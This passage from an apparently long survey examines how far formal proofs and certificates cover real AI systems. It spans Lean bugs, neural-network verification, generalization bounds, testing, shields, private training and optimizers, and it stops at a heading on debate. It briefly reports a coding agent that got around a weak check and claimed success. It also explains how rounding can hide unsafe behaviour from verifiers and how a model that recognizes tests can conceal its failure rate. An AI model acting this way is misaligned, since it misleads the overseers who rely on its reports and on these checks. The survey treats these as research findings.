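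*The Prover Is the Judge* describes similar defects, including an encoder that was correct for only one set of parameters. It also describes an agent that got around a weak check and reported success. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents wrote verified programs that check the answers of other solvers. Independent reviews and tests found several errors that the agents' own checks had missed. An operator therefore needs checks that the agent cannot influence.

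The same concern applies to machine-checked learning theory. *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to write a Lean version of its proof, and other copies of GPT-6 Astra to judge whether that version matched the paper. Lean can confirm that the formal proof is valid, but not that the formal theorem means the same as the one in the text. Copies of one model may also overlook the same mismatch. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) instead lists where its formal statements differ from the prose, giving readers specific differences to check.

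The proof assistant itself can be wrong. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits (2026) reported a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that made it accept a bogus short proof of the theorem. Software beneath the verified code can also fail. A post on kirancodes.me describes testing a verified compression program with more than 105 million automatically generated runs. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found one in the software that runs Lean programs and a flaw in an unverified part of the compression program.

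### Rounding, random numbers and trained weights

Most proofs about learning use real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In the common double-precision format, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 comes out as 0, and positive numbers smaller than about 10^−324 become 0. A Bayesian learner that multiplies 1,100 probabilities of one half therefore ends up with a weight of zero, even for a true hypothesis. Programmers can avoid this by storing the logarithms of the weights, but a proof about exact weights would not reveal the problem.

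Rounding errors can also invalidate proofs about a finished network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) studied verifiers, programs that check whether small changes to an input can change a network's answer. They found inputs to a trained network that contradicted one verifier's claims, and they constructed networks that made another verifier give wrong results. Someone who supplies a network could therefore exploit rounding to hide unsafe behaviour from the verifier.

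A proof can also describe a different computation from the one that runs. *TorchLean* (2026) notes that a robustness certificate that assumes the wrong padding or attention mask is still valid, but for a network that isn't in use. TorchLean reduces this risk by using one formal definition of the network to run, train and verify it.

Proofs about randomized algorithms also assume independent random draws, but most programs compute "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed. With a 32-bit seed, an agent has at most 4.3 billion possible sequences of draws, whereas 1,000 fair coin tosses have about 10^301 possible results. The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore almost 1, which is too large to give a useful regret bound. The agent will usually still perform as well as the ideal one, because most environments do not respond to the seed. But an opponent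 who works out the seed can predict every random choice. Cryptographic generators protect against this, on the unproven assumption that certain computations are hard.

Engineers can in principle close these gaps with more detailed proofs, but trained weights pose a different problem. Refinement needs a specification, and nobody can write one that gives the right answer for every image a car's camera might record, which is why engineers train a network to recognize pedestrians. Certigrad's theorem holds whether the network was trained on correctly labelled images or on images where every pedestrian is labelled "road". Refinement can cover the training algorithm, the code that runs the network and any monitor that can override it, but evidence about what the network has learned has to come from examining the trained network.

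## Checking the trained system itself

A certificate is evidence that a particular trained system has a stated property, such as staying close to an ideal policy on the inputs it will receive. An engineer can try to prove the property for every input in some set, derive a bound from the training data, test the system on a sample of inputs, or let a separate program block the system's actions.

### Formal verification

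A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and tries to prove that no input in the set leads to an unsafe output. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that this problem is NP-hard. Tools for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, meaning any proof they produce is valid, but they may fail to prove a property that holds.

Most tools rely on bound propagation, which starts from the range of the inputs and works out a range for each neuron, layer by layer. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) takes an example with two inputs and two neurons from Gehr and colleagues. The inputs are

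$$x_1=1+\tfrac a2+\tfrac b2,\qquad x_2=2+\tfrac a2+\tfrac c2$$

where *a*, *b* and *c* can each be anything from −1 to 1. The first neuron computes 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ and the second computes *x*₂. Each then replaces a negative result with 0, a rule called ReLU. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the first neuron never outputs more than 2.5.

1. The simplest method treats the inputs separately. Since *x*₁ lies between 0 and 2 and *x*₂ between 1 and 3, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −3 and 3, and the proof fails.
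2. The inputs share the term *a*, so *x*₁ cannot be 2 while *x*₂ is 1. A verifier that keeps the formulas finds that 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ = *a*/2 + *b* − *c*/2, which lies between −2 and 2. The proof now succeeds.
3. To continue to the next layer, the verifier needs a linear description of the ReLU. If *y* lies between −2 and 2, the neuron's output lies between *y*/2 and *y*/2 + 1. This description is correct but loose, because it allows an output of −1, which the real neuron never produces.

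The looseness grows from layer to layer. A verifier can remove it by treating positive and negative *y* as separate cases, but 50 such neurons can produce 2^50 cases, or about 10^15.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 tools performed on networks with about 100 to 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, settled 3,108. The largest network was no bigger than the largest in the previous year's competition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

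The problems with the largest networks cover very small sets of inputs. For the network with 138 million parameters, an image classifier, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, but each concerns slight changes to the pixels of a single image. Proofs about wide ranges of inputs mostly concern small networks:

- ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks with 13,000 parameters and five inputs that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Three tools settled all 186 problems, with a limit of about two minutes for each. Some of these problems originally took days.
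- In a benchmark called cersyve, a network has to show that a controller stays within its safety constraints from every state in a bounded region. The tasks have two to six state variables and the networks at most 4,000 parameters. The best tools proved six of the 12 networks correct and found counterexamples for the other six.
- LinearizeNN comes closest to the premise of an approximation theorem. A network with 203,000 parameters steers a taxiing aircraft, and its output must stay within a stated margin of a simple linear model throughout a region. α,β-CROWN proved 59 of 60 cases and found a counterexample to the other. The real controller sees camera images, so the researchers joined it to a second network that generates images from four numbers. The proofs therefore cover only the images that this generator can produce.

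Developers can make a network easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One network trained for this purpose classified 83.5% of test images correctly, but the verifier α,β-CROWN could certify only 66.0% of the images against changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel.

The verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. The organizers usually do not know the right answer, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of 200 problems about small vision transformers, one tool claimed 200 proofs while α,β-CROWN claimed 123. The designers had removed the cases with known counterexamples, so the benchmark can't show whether the 200 proofs are valid. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that another program can check.

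Those vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, far fewer than a language model. Language models also have too many possible inputs to check one by one. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead examines the inside of the network. It certifies how attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, behaves in small neighbourhoods of particular inputs. It covers the first two layers of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on five samples. Certifying an attention pattern in an early layer does not limit the model's final output.

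### Compact proofs

Knowing how a network works might let a verifier check far fewer cases. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues tested this idea on one-layer transformers that output the largest number in a list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, a proof by exhaustion has to run the network on about 17 million lists. Suppose the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and then copies it. Such a network scores each number separately against the last one in the list, so a proof can compare two candidates at a time for each possible last number, which takes about 260,000 combinations.

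The proof gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy. This bound is below the true accuracy because the proof has to assume the worst about every part of the network that the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case assumptions compound, which they call a key obstacle. They also could not do much to shorten the part of the proof about copying. The networks had no multilayer perceptrons, which hold most of the parameters in a typical language model.

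*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses compact proofs to grade explanations of a network. A good explanation leads to a short proof and a tight bound. The paper also cites later work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. The bound applies only to average performance, which is a drawback for safety. A proof that a network is right on at least 95% of lists does not show which lists, if any, it gets wrong.

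### Generalization bounds

A generalization bound limits a network's average loss on new data, given its average loss on the training data. Suppose the loss on each example is between 0 and 1. For a network chosen in advance and *n* independent examples, the probability that the average loss on the examples is more than *t* below the true average is at most e^(−2*nt*²). Training chooses the network after seeing the examples, so the bound has to hold for every network that training might have chosen. The proof therefore divides a permitted failure probability δ among all networks and gives a share of 2^(−*C*)δ to a network that compresses to *C* bits. With a suitable code, these shares add up to at most δ. Solving for *t* shows that with probability at least 1 − δ,

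$$\text{true loss}\;\le\;\text{training loss}+\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to networks chosen at random. Roughly, they replace *C* ln 2 with the KL divergence of the distribution of trained networks from a prior fixed before training.

With ten million training documents, a network that compresses to a million bits has a true loss at most 0.19 above its training loss. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters and no compression, the formula gives a gap of more than 23, which researchers call a vacuous bound because no loss exceeds 1.

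In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, the largest of which had more than 800 million parameters. They did this by restricting training so that the trained model compresses well. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) reports that these compressed models wrote ungrammatical text. It counts tokens instead of documents, which makes *n* much larger, and gives bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. Successive tokens are not independent, so the proof needs a different inequality, and the bounds apply to newly sampled next tokens in contexts from the training data. Finzi and colleagues proved in 2025 that the gap should shrink as models grow, if developers increase the training data in proportion.

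All these bounds concern average prediction loss. A disastrous answer to one prompt in a million changes an average loss between 0 and 1 by at most a millionth, which is too small to show up in a bound with a gap of 0.19. A bound on the loss also does not show how close the model is to an ideal predictor. The approximation error is the difference between the model's loss and the ideal predictor's loss. Even the ideal predictor has some loss, because text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows how large that loss is on human text.

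### Testing

Fresh test data give a much tighter bound than training data because nobody used them to choose the network, so *C* drops out of the formula. For ten million independent examples and 95% confidence, the gap falls to about 0.0004. The bound is tighter still if no failures occur. A system with failure rate *p* passes all *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about e^(−*pn*). If *p* is above 3/*n*, this probability is below 5%. After *n* trials without a failure, an operator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3/*n*.

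Showing that a system fails at most once in a million uses takes three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure. If people spend five minutes judging each trial, three million trials take about 125 person-years. A developer who retrains the system after a failure has to start the trials again, because the earlier ones tested a different system.

The calculation assumes that the trials come from the same distribution as the system's actual use. If some inputs are up to 100 times as common in use as in testing, the bound becomes 300/*n*, and the operator needs 300 million trials. If some inputs never occur in testing, there is no bound. One of the competition's traffic-sign networks, described by Ladner and colleagues, was trained on German signs. It misclassified 3.6% of German test images, 11.8% of Belgian ones and 18.5% of Chinese ones, although the researchers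 tested it only on types of sign that also exist in Germany.

The distribution can also change because someone is looking for failures. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents did not indicate that an attacker would win 97% of games against it. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), considers continuing to train a system on the inputs it receives in use. Continued training reduces the shift but bounds only the average regret, so single errors can still occur. The agenda lists keeping the error rate below ε during deployment as an open problem.

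A model that recognizes tests breaks the assumption in another way. Suppose a model misbehaves in one in 1,000 real uses, but recognizes 99% of tests and behaves well in those. It then misbehaves in only one test in 100,000. Testers who run 100,000 trials have a 37% chance of seeing no failures, and would then conclude that the failure rate is at most 0.003%, when the rate in real use is 0.1%. If the model recognizes every test, running more trials will not reveal the failures.

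*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models distinguish tests from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly identify which was the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found evidence that being aware of a test causes models to take fewer covert actions.

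### Shields

A shield is a program that stops a learner from taking unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) describes two versions. One gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from at each step. The other checks the action the learner has chosen and replaces it only if it is unsafe. In both versions, the safety guarantee does not depend on what the learner has learned.

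Someone first has to build a model of how the environment can respond to each action. A program then marks every state in which the harm has happened. It then marks any state where every available action might lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until there are no more to mark. In the remaining states, the shield allows only actions that cannot lead to a marked state. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) describes this as a game in which the controller must be able to stay safe whatever the environment does.

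Suppose a tank overflows above 100 litres, and a valve, once open, stays open for three minutes and lets in up to 2 litres a minute. At 95 litres, opening the valve could bring the tank to 101 litres, so the shield forbids opening it. At 94 litres, the shield allows it. If the valve actually lets in 3 litres a minute, opening it at 94 litres can bring the tank to 103 litres, even though the shield is working as designed.

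*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically for small grid worlds, where an agent must avoid lava or an adversary, and computes the shield once before training. It can do this because a program already defines the grid world completely. For a physical environment, engineers have to write the model themselves and leave out most of the detail, because the full system has too many states to check. They must be right that the details they omit do not affect safety.

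On a slippery surface, every action may carry some risk, so a shield can instead allow actions whose risk is below a threshold. But limiting the risk of each action does not by itself limit the risk of a whole run, as in the exploding bandit experiment. The guardrail in Scientist AI has the same position as a shield, but its model is a trained network, so it depends on that network converging.

### Matching certificates to theorems

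Singh and Yee's bound requires value estimates close to the optimal values in every state, but the optimal values are unknown. A verifier could instead check that each estimate is within ε′ of the value that one exact round of value iteration would give. If this holds in every state, the estimates are within ε′/(1−γ) of the optimum. For γ = 0.99, keeping the loss below 1 out of 100 then requires ε′ below about 0.00005. The verifier also needs a model of the environment. In one competition benchmark, a proof that a controller keeps a small drone stable uses a network trained to approximate the drone's dynamics, so the proof does not cover errors in that approximation.

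Testing works well for DAgger's bound because an operator can compare the learner with the expert on the states the learner reaches, as long as the environment stays the same. For a distilled network, an engineer could also try to prove that the student's output stays within ε of the teacher's on a whole set of inputs. The specification format the competition introduced in 2026 makes such comparisons easier to state because it can describe properties of more than one network.

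Results about Bayesian predictors, such as Li and Teng's, need a bound on how much the trained model's loss exceeds that of the exact posterior. Testing can provide this bound for artificial tasks whose posterior is known, but for human text neither testing nor a generalization bound can separate the excess loss from the unavoidable loss. Some proofs about AI oversight assume that training has reached an equilibrium of a game, and AISI asks whether learning theory could provide a way to detect when a model is close enough to that equilibrium.

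No number of successful trials can establish the premise that an action has probability zero. A shield can enforce that premise without any bound on the network's error, provided a program can recognize the action in advance. It is easy to block the command that deletes a user's files, for example, but blocking every message that might persuade the user to delete them would require a model of how people respond to text, and engineers have no verified one.

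## Learning theory that became working algorithms

Several widely used learning algorithms came out of theoretical work. UCT, for example, came from the theory of multi-armed bandit problems. Sometimes the original guarantee still applies to the software that people run. In other cases, engineers kept the algorithm but lost the guarantee, or kept only the idea behind the algorithm.

### Differentially private training

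A network can memorize parts of its training data, such as somebody's phone number, and reveal them later. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. A randomized training algorithm *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record and every set *S* of possible results,

$$P(M(D)\in S)\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)+\delta$$

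If ε = 2 and δ is negligible, an outcome with a 1% probability when someone's record is excluded has at most a 7.4% probability when it is included.

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, showed how to train neural networks under this constraint. Each step of their algorithm, DP-SGD, works as follows:

1. It picks each training example independently with a small probability, such as 1%.
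2. It computes a separate gradient for each chosen example and clips it, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a limit *C* to length *C*.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σ*C*, and uses the result to update the weights.
4. A separate calculation, the privacy accountant, updates the total privacy cost so far.

After clipping, one example can change the sum by at most *C*, and the noise masks a change of that size. The proof therefore does not depend on the network's design or on whether training succeeds. The guarantee holds even against someone who can read all the weights, and nothing people later do with the network can weaken it unless they use the training data again.

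Better theory also improved the guarantee without changing the algorithm. For σ = 4, a 1% sampling probability, 10,000 steps and δ = 10^−5, the best earlier theorem gave an ε of 9.34, which allows probabilities to differ by up to a factor of about 11,000. The accounting method of Abadi and colleagues gave an ε of 1.26, which reduces that factor to about 3.5.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a billion-parameter language model that Google trained with DP-SGD. The privacy guarantee is an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The researchers tested the model on about a million excerpts from its training data and detected no memorization, while all the earlier Gemma models in the comparison reproduced some text. However, the model answered only 11% of the questions on a trivia test, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. The researchers judged it about as useful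 as non-private models from about five years earlier. The guarantee also applies to each sequence rather than each person. The training data can include the same document up to seven times, and if a text appears in seven sequences, the simplest bound allows its inclusion to change the probability of an output by a factor of e^14, or about 1.2 million.

### Bugs and rounding in private training

In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues tested published code for a variant of DP-SGD with a claimed ε of 0.21 on a set of handwritten digits. They trained 100,000 networks on the original data and 100,000 on the same data plus one mislabelled image. A simple test of how well each network had learned that image flagged 4,922 networks in the second group and 174 in the first. The claimed ε allows a ratio of about 1.23, but the observed ratio was 28, which puts the true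 ε above 2.79 with near certainty. The programmers had divided by the number of examples in a batch one time too many, which made the noise 4,096 times too small.

Such mistakes are common. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb et al., 2026) examined 12 privacy libraries and found 13 violations, even though it stopped checking each algorithm after the first bug. Most were in the code around the noise mechanisms, not in the proofs. In one library, certain settings reduced the noise to zero. Another ran two private computations on the same data but counted the privacy loss from only one.

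Ilya Mironov discovered that computer arithmetic can also leak information. Suppose a program adds noise to a count that is either 0 or 1, then publishes a result close to 0.1. *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022) explains that double-precision numbers are more finely spaced near zero. Near 0.1 they are multiples of 2^−56, but near −0.9 they are multiples of 2^−53. If the count is 1, the noise must be about −0.9, so the result is a multiple of 2^−53. If the count is 0 and the noise uses every available digit, about seven in eight results near 0.1 are not multiples of 2^−53, and each of these proves that the count was 0.

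*Are We There Yet?* (2021) shows that a floating-point attack works against DP-SGD too. Restricting the noise to whole numbers prevents the attack, but the time a computer takes to generate that noise can reveal how large it is. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues, 2022) shows that rounding and overflow can let one record change a simple sum by far more than the proofs assume. The problem affected essentially every differential privacy library, and the paper proposes several repairs.

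The proof also assumes that the program picks examples independently, but as Abadi and colleagues noted in 2016, programmers usually shuffle the data and cut it into batches, which is faster. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) proved that shuffling can give much weaker privacy. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by attacking a small image classifier with a claimed ε of 1. With batches of 100 examples, the attack showed that the true ε was at least 3.46. With batches of 1,000, it gave a lower bound of only 0.96, which is consistent with the claim. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a practical way to pick examples almost as the proof requires, and Google adapted it for VaultGemma.

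### Counterfactual regret minimization

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least a fixed average result, called the value of the game, against any opponent. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), published in 2007, finds these strategies for games with hidden information, such as poker.

The program plays against itself. At each decision point, it keeps a running total for every action of how much better that action would have done than the program's actual play, weighted by how likely the cards and the opponent were to lead there. This total is the action's regret. The program then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If the totals are 3 for raising, 1 for calling and −2 for folding, it raises 75% of the time and calls 25% of the time. After *T* rounds, a player's total regret over the whole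 game satisfies

$$R_T\;\le\;|I|\,L\,\sqrt{A\,T}$$

where |*I*| is the number of decision points, *A* is the number of actions and *L* is the range of possible winnings. *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* (2014) also states the theorem that makes this useful. If both players' average regret is at most ε, their average strategies are within 2ε of an equilibrium.

In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) applied a variant called CFR+ to two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Merging equivalent hands left 1.38 × 10^13 decision points. The regret bound is far too loose to be useful at this scale. Even if *L* were a single big blind, the game's basic stake, it would take more than 10^32 rounds for the bound on average regret to fall below a thousandth of a big blind. The computation took over 900 CPU-years, which is enough for at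 most a few million rounds even at one clock cycle per decision point.

The researchers could measure the finished strategy's exploitability, so they did not have to rely on the bound. Exploitability is how far the strategy's average result falls below the value of the game against an opponent who plays the best possible counter-strategy. The calculation covers the whole game and does not depend on how the program found the strategy, so it accounts for shortcuts that the proof does not cover, such as rounding the regrets to whole numbers to make them compress well.

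According to *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024), the final exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays about 61 million hands. Even over that many hands, luck can easily shift the average result by a thousandth of a big blind per hand, so Bowling and colleagues call heads-up limit Texas hold'em essentially solved. CFR+ differs from CFR mainly in resetting negative regrets to zero. It has a similar regret bound but converges much faster in practice. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) attributes CFR+'s success partly to engineering choices.

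The game is far larger when players can choose their own bet sizes, and *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Bowling, 2016) notes that computing exact exploitability is infeasible. Researchers can only search for strategies that beat a program, whose winnings give a lower bound on its exploitability. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that such a search beat several leading programs by more than they would have lost by folding every hand. One strategy, computed for a limited set of bet sizes, was not beaten by opponents who used only those sizes but lost about 2.4 big blinds per hand when they used others. The search found no weakness in the program DeepStack, but this does not prove that none exists.

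CFR's proof also assumes that players remember everything they have seen, but programmers often save memory by having the program discard details. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues, 2012) extended the bound to one class of games in which players forget some of what they have seen.

### AdaBoost and support vector machines

In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a weak learner, which does only slightly better than guessing, can always be turned into an accurate one. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it can, and in 1995 he and Yoav Freund introduced a practical method, AdaBoost. It trains a series of simple classifiers and combines them in a weighted vote. After each round, it increases the weight of the examples the latest classifier got wrong. The increase is large enough that this classifier would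 do no better than chance on the reweighted data, so the next one has to find a different pattern.

If each classifier misclassifies at most a fraction ½ − γ of the examples by weight, their combined vote after *T* rounds misclassifies at most a fraction e^(−2γ²*T*) of the training examples. With 10,000 training examples and classifiers that each have a weighted error of 45%, the vote makes no training errors after 1,843 rounds.

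This theorem still holds, but the first explanation of AdaBoost's success on new data failed. The original bound got worse with every round, which suggested that long training would eventually do harm. In 1998, Schapire, Freund and colleagues described a letter-recognition experiment in which the vote made no training errors after five rounds, but its error on new data fell from 8.4% to 3.1% by round 1,000. They argued that the margins, meaning how decisively the vote favours the right answer, continue to grow after the last training error disappears. Leo Breiman then built a variant that achieved larger minimum margins but did worse on new data, so minimum margins could not be the full explanation. Other researchers reinterpreted AdaBoost as minimizing a particular loss function step by step, which helped lead to gradient boosting, still a standard method for tabular data.

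Support vector machines grew out of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis's theory of how many examples a learner needs. The method separates two classes with the boundary that is furthest from the nearest examples. If all examples lie within a distance *R* of some centre, and the boundary is at least *m* away from each, the number of examples needed grows with *R*²/*m*² rather than with the number of input variables.

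The first version of this argument required choosing *m* before seeing the data, but the method finds *m* from the data. In 1998, John Shawe-Taylor and colleagues published a proof that allows for this. The bounds are usually too loose to guide practice, so users tend to choose settings by testing on held-out data. A different guarantee, about training, is still useful in practice. Because training is a convex problem, every local optimum is also a global one, and a solver can compute a limit on how far its answer is from the best one.

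### From conservative policy iteration to PPO

In 2002, Sham Kakade and John Langford proposed conservative policy iteration, which mixes a small share of a new policy into the old one. They proved that each step improves performance if the share is small enough. John Schulman and colleagues extended the result to general policies in 2015. Let *J*(π′) be the new policy's expected discounted reward, and let *L*_π(π′) be an estimate of it from the states that the old policy π visits. If no action is better or worse than the old policy's average by more than *A*_max, then

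$$J(\pi')\;\ge\;L_\pi(\pi')-\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot|s)\big)$$

An update that raises the right-hand side above *J*(π) is certain to improve the policy. But for γ = 0.99 and *A*_max = 1, the KL divergence is multiplied by 39,600. An update with a predicted gain of 1 is therefore certain to help only if the divergence stays below about 0.000025 nats in every state.

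Such small steps make learning very slow. The algorithm that Schulman and colleagues actually ran, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), drops the penalty and instead limits the average divergence over sampled states, typically to 0.01 nats. If the divergence were 0.01 in every state, the theorem's penalty would be 396 and the predicted gain at most 100, so the theorem no longer guarantees improvement.

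Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from 2017, is simpler still. It compares the probability of each sampled action under the new and old policies. In the usual version, once an action that went well has become 1.2 times as likely, it no longer affects the update. This removes the incentive to raise the action's probability further but does not cap it, because updates from other samples can still increase it.

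Andrew Ilyas and colleagues later found that, with the usual amount of data, these algorithms' gradient estimates correlated poorly with the true gradient, and that the objective being optimized often failed to match the reward. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of PPO's advantage over TRPO to details that appeared only in the code or as side remarks, and found that these details also fundamentally change how such algorithms work. Only the original theorem's advice to change a policy gradually remains, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that PPO's implementation, including choices such as how to rescale the estimates in each batch, is part of the algorithm.

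### AdaGrad, Adam, Shampoo and Muon

An optimizer sets how far each of a network's weights moves in response to the gradient. In 2011, John Duchi, Elad Hazan and Yoram Singer derived AdaGrad from a regret bound for convex problems. It divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of that weight's past squared gradients. Since this sum never shrinks, the steps can become too small in long runs. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, replaces the sum with a moving average in which older gradients count less. Kingma and Ba also published a proof that Adam converges on convex problems, but the proof was wrong.

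*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi et al., 2019) identified the error and constructed problems on which Adam fails. In an example of this kind, the optimizer adjusts a number *x* between −1 and 1. The gradient is 3 on every third step and −1 on the other two, so it adds up to 1 over three steps and the best *x* is −1. Suppose Adam runs without momentum (its averaging of the gradients themselves), and each new squared gradient makes up 90% of its moving average. Adam divides each gradient by the square root of that average, which is about 2.9 for the large gradient and about 1.3 and 1.04 for the small ones. In units of the step size, *x* moves by −1.05, +0.76 and +0.97, so it drifts towards 1, the worst possible value.

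With the usual setting, where each new squared gradient makes up 0.1% of the average, Adam moves in the right direction in this example, but it still fails on other convex problems. Reddi and colleagues proposed a corrected version, AMSGrad. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (2019) then found and fixed a mistake in AMSGrad's proof as well. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) notes that the AMSGrad proof requires a certain setting to decrease over time, while users typically keep it constant. According to *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026), an Adam variant called AdamW is still the default for training large models.

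Shampoo, published in 2018 by Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer, extends AdaGrad to whole matrices of weights and has its own regret bound for convex problems. If it uses only the latest gradient matrix *G* and discards its memory of earlier ones, the update has a simple form. Write *G* as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* describe directions and Σ holds their strengths, and suppose that no strength is zero. Then

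$$(GG^{\top})^{-1/4}\,G\,(G^{\top}G)^{-1/4}\;=\;UV^{\top}$$

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes a running average of gradients and gives all its directions equal strength. It does this only roughly, with a few matrix multiplications, because an exact calculation would take too long.

Developers have since used Muon for models trained on trillions of tokens. *DMuon* (2026) describes software that keeps Muon's time per step within 2% of AdamW's on average. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports a pilot on about 25 billion tokens, run to choose between the two. Using Muon for most of the weights reduced the volatility of the gradients from 0.191 to 0.077, so the developers adopted it for those weights and kept AdamW for the rest. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) says that researchers still have a poor understanding of when or why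 Muon is better. Its advantage typically comes early in training, and the paper's experiments suggest switching to AdamW later. Shampoo's regret bound has no role in these decisions because it doesn't cover Muon's shortcuts or the non-convex problem of training a network.

### Practice ahead of theory

In most of deep learning, working algorithms came before the theory. Engineers adopted deep convolutional networks for images, and later transformers for text, because they worked better in tests, though no theorem had predicted that they would. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on randomly assigned labels, and the networks learned almost all of them. Classical bounds give no useful guarantee for networks flexible enough to do this, and an engineer who followed those bounds would have built much smaller ones. Yet the same networks did well on new images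 when they were trained on correct labels.

Engineers have also kept using methods whose original explanations failed, such as batch normalization. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2015, arguing that it helps by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable. Three years later, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues added noise that made these distributions unstable again, and the networks still trained well.

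### Why some guarantees last

DP-SGD kept its guarantee because clipping and noise enforce it at every step, whatever the network learns. In limit hold'em, the regret bound was too weak to guarantee the quality of the finished strategy, but a measurement of that strategy did. TRPO's designers also had a rule that would have enforced improvement, but it made learning too slow, and they could judge a policy by its rewards without a proof. A privacy leak is harder to notice than low rewards, so developers have a reason to accept a less accurate model in return for a proof.

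Both lasting guarantees concern properties with exact definitions. A program can compute the length of a gradient or the value of a poker hand, but nobody has a comparable formula for whether an AI system's advice will harm someone. Even an exact definition may leave out what people care about. For example, VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of tokens instead of a person.

These cases are also a biased sample, because almost all are algorithms that became famous. They show that a theorem can lead to useful software, but not how often this happens. To estimate that, someone would have to start from the theorems, for example by taking every algorithm published with a regret bound in a given year and counting the ones that were ever used.

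## Alignment designs drawn from theorems and what they ask of engineers

A theorem can also guide the design of an AI system, because its assumptions specify what engineers would have to supply. One proposed design trains language models by having them debate each other, which developers could try with existing models. Another, infra-Bayesianism, replaces the learner itself and so far runs only on toy problems.

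### The debate safety case

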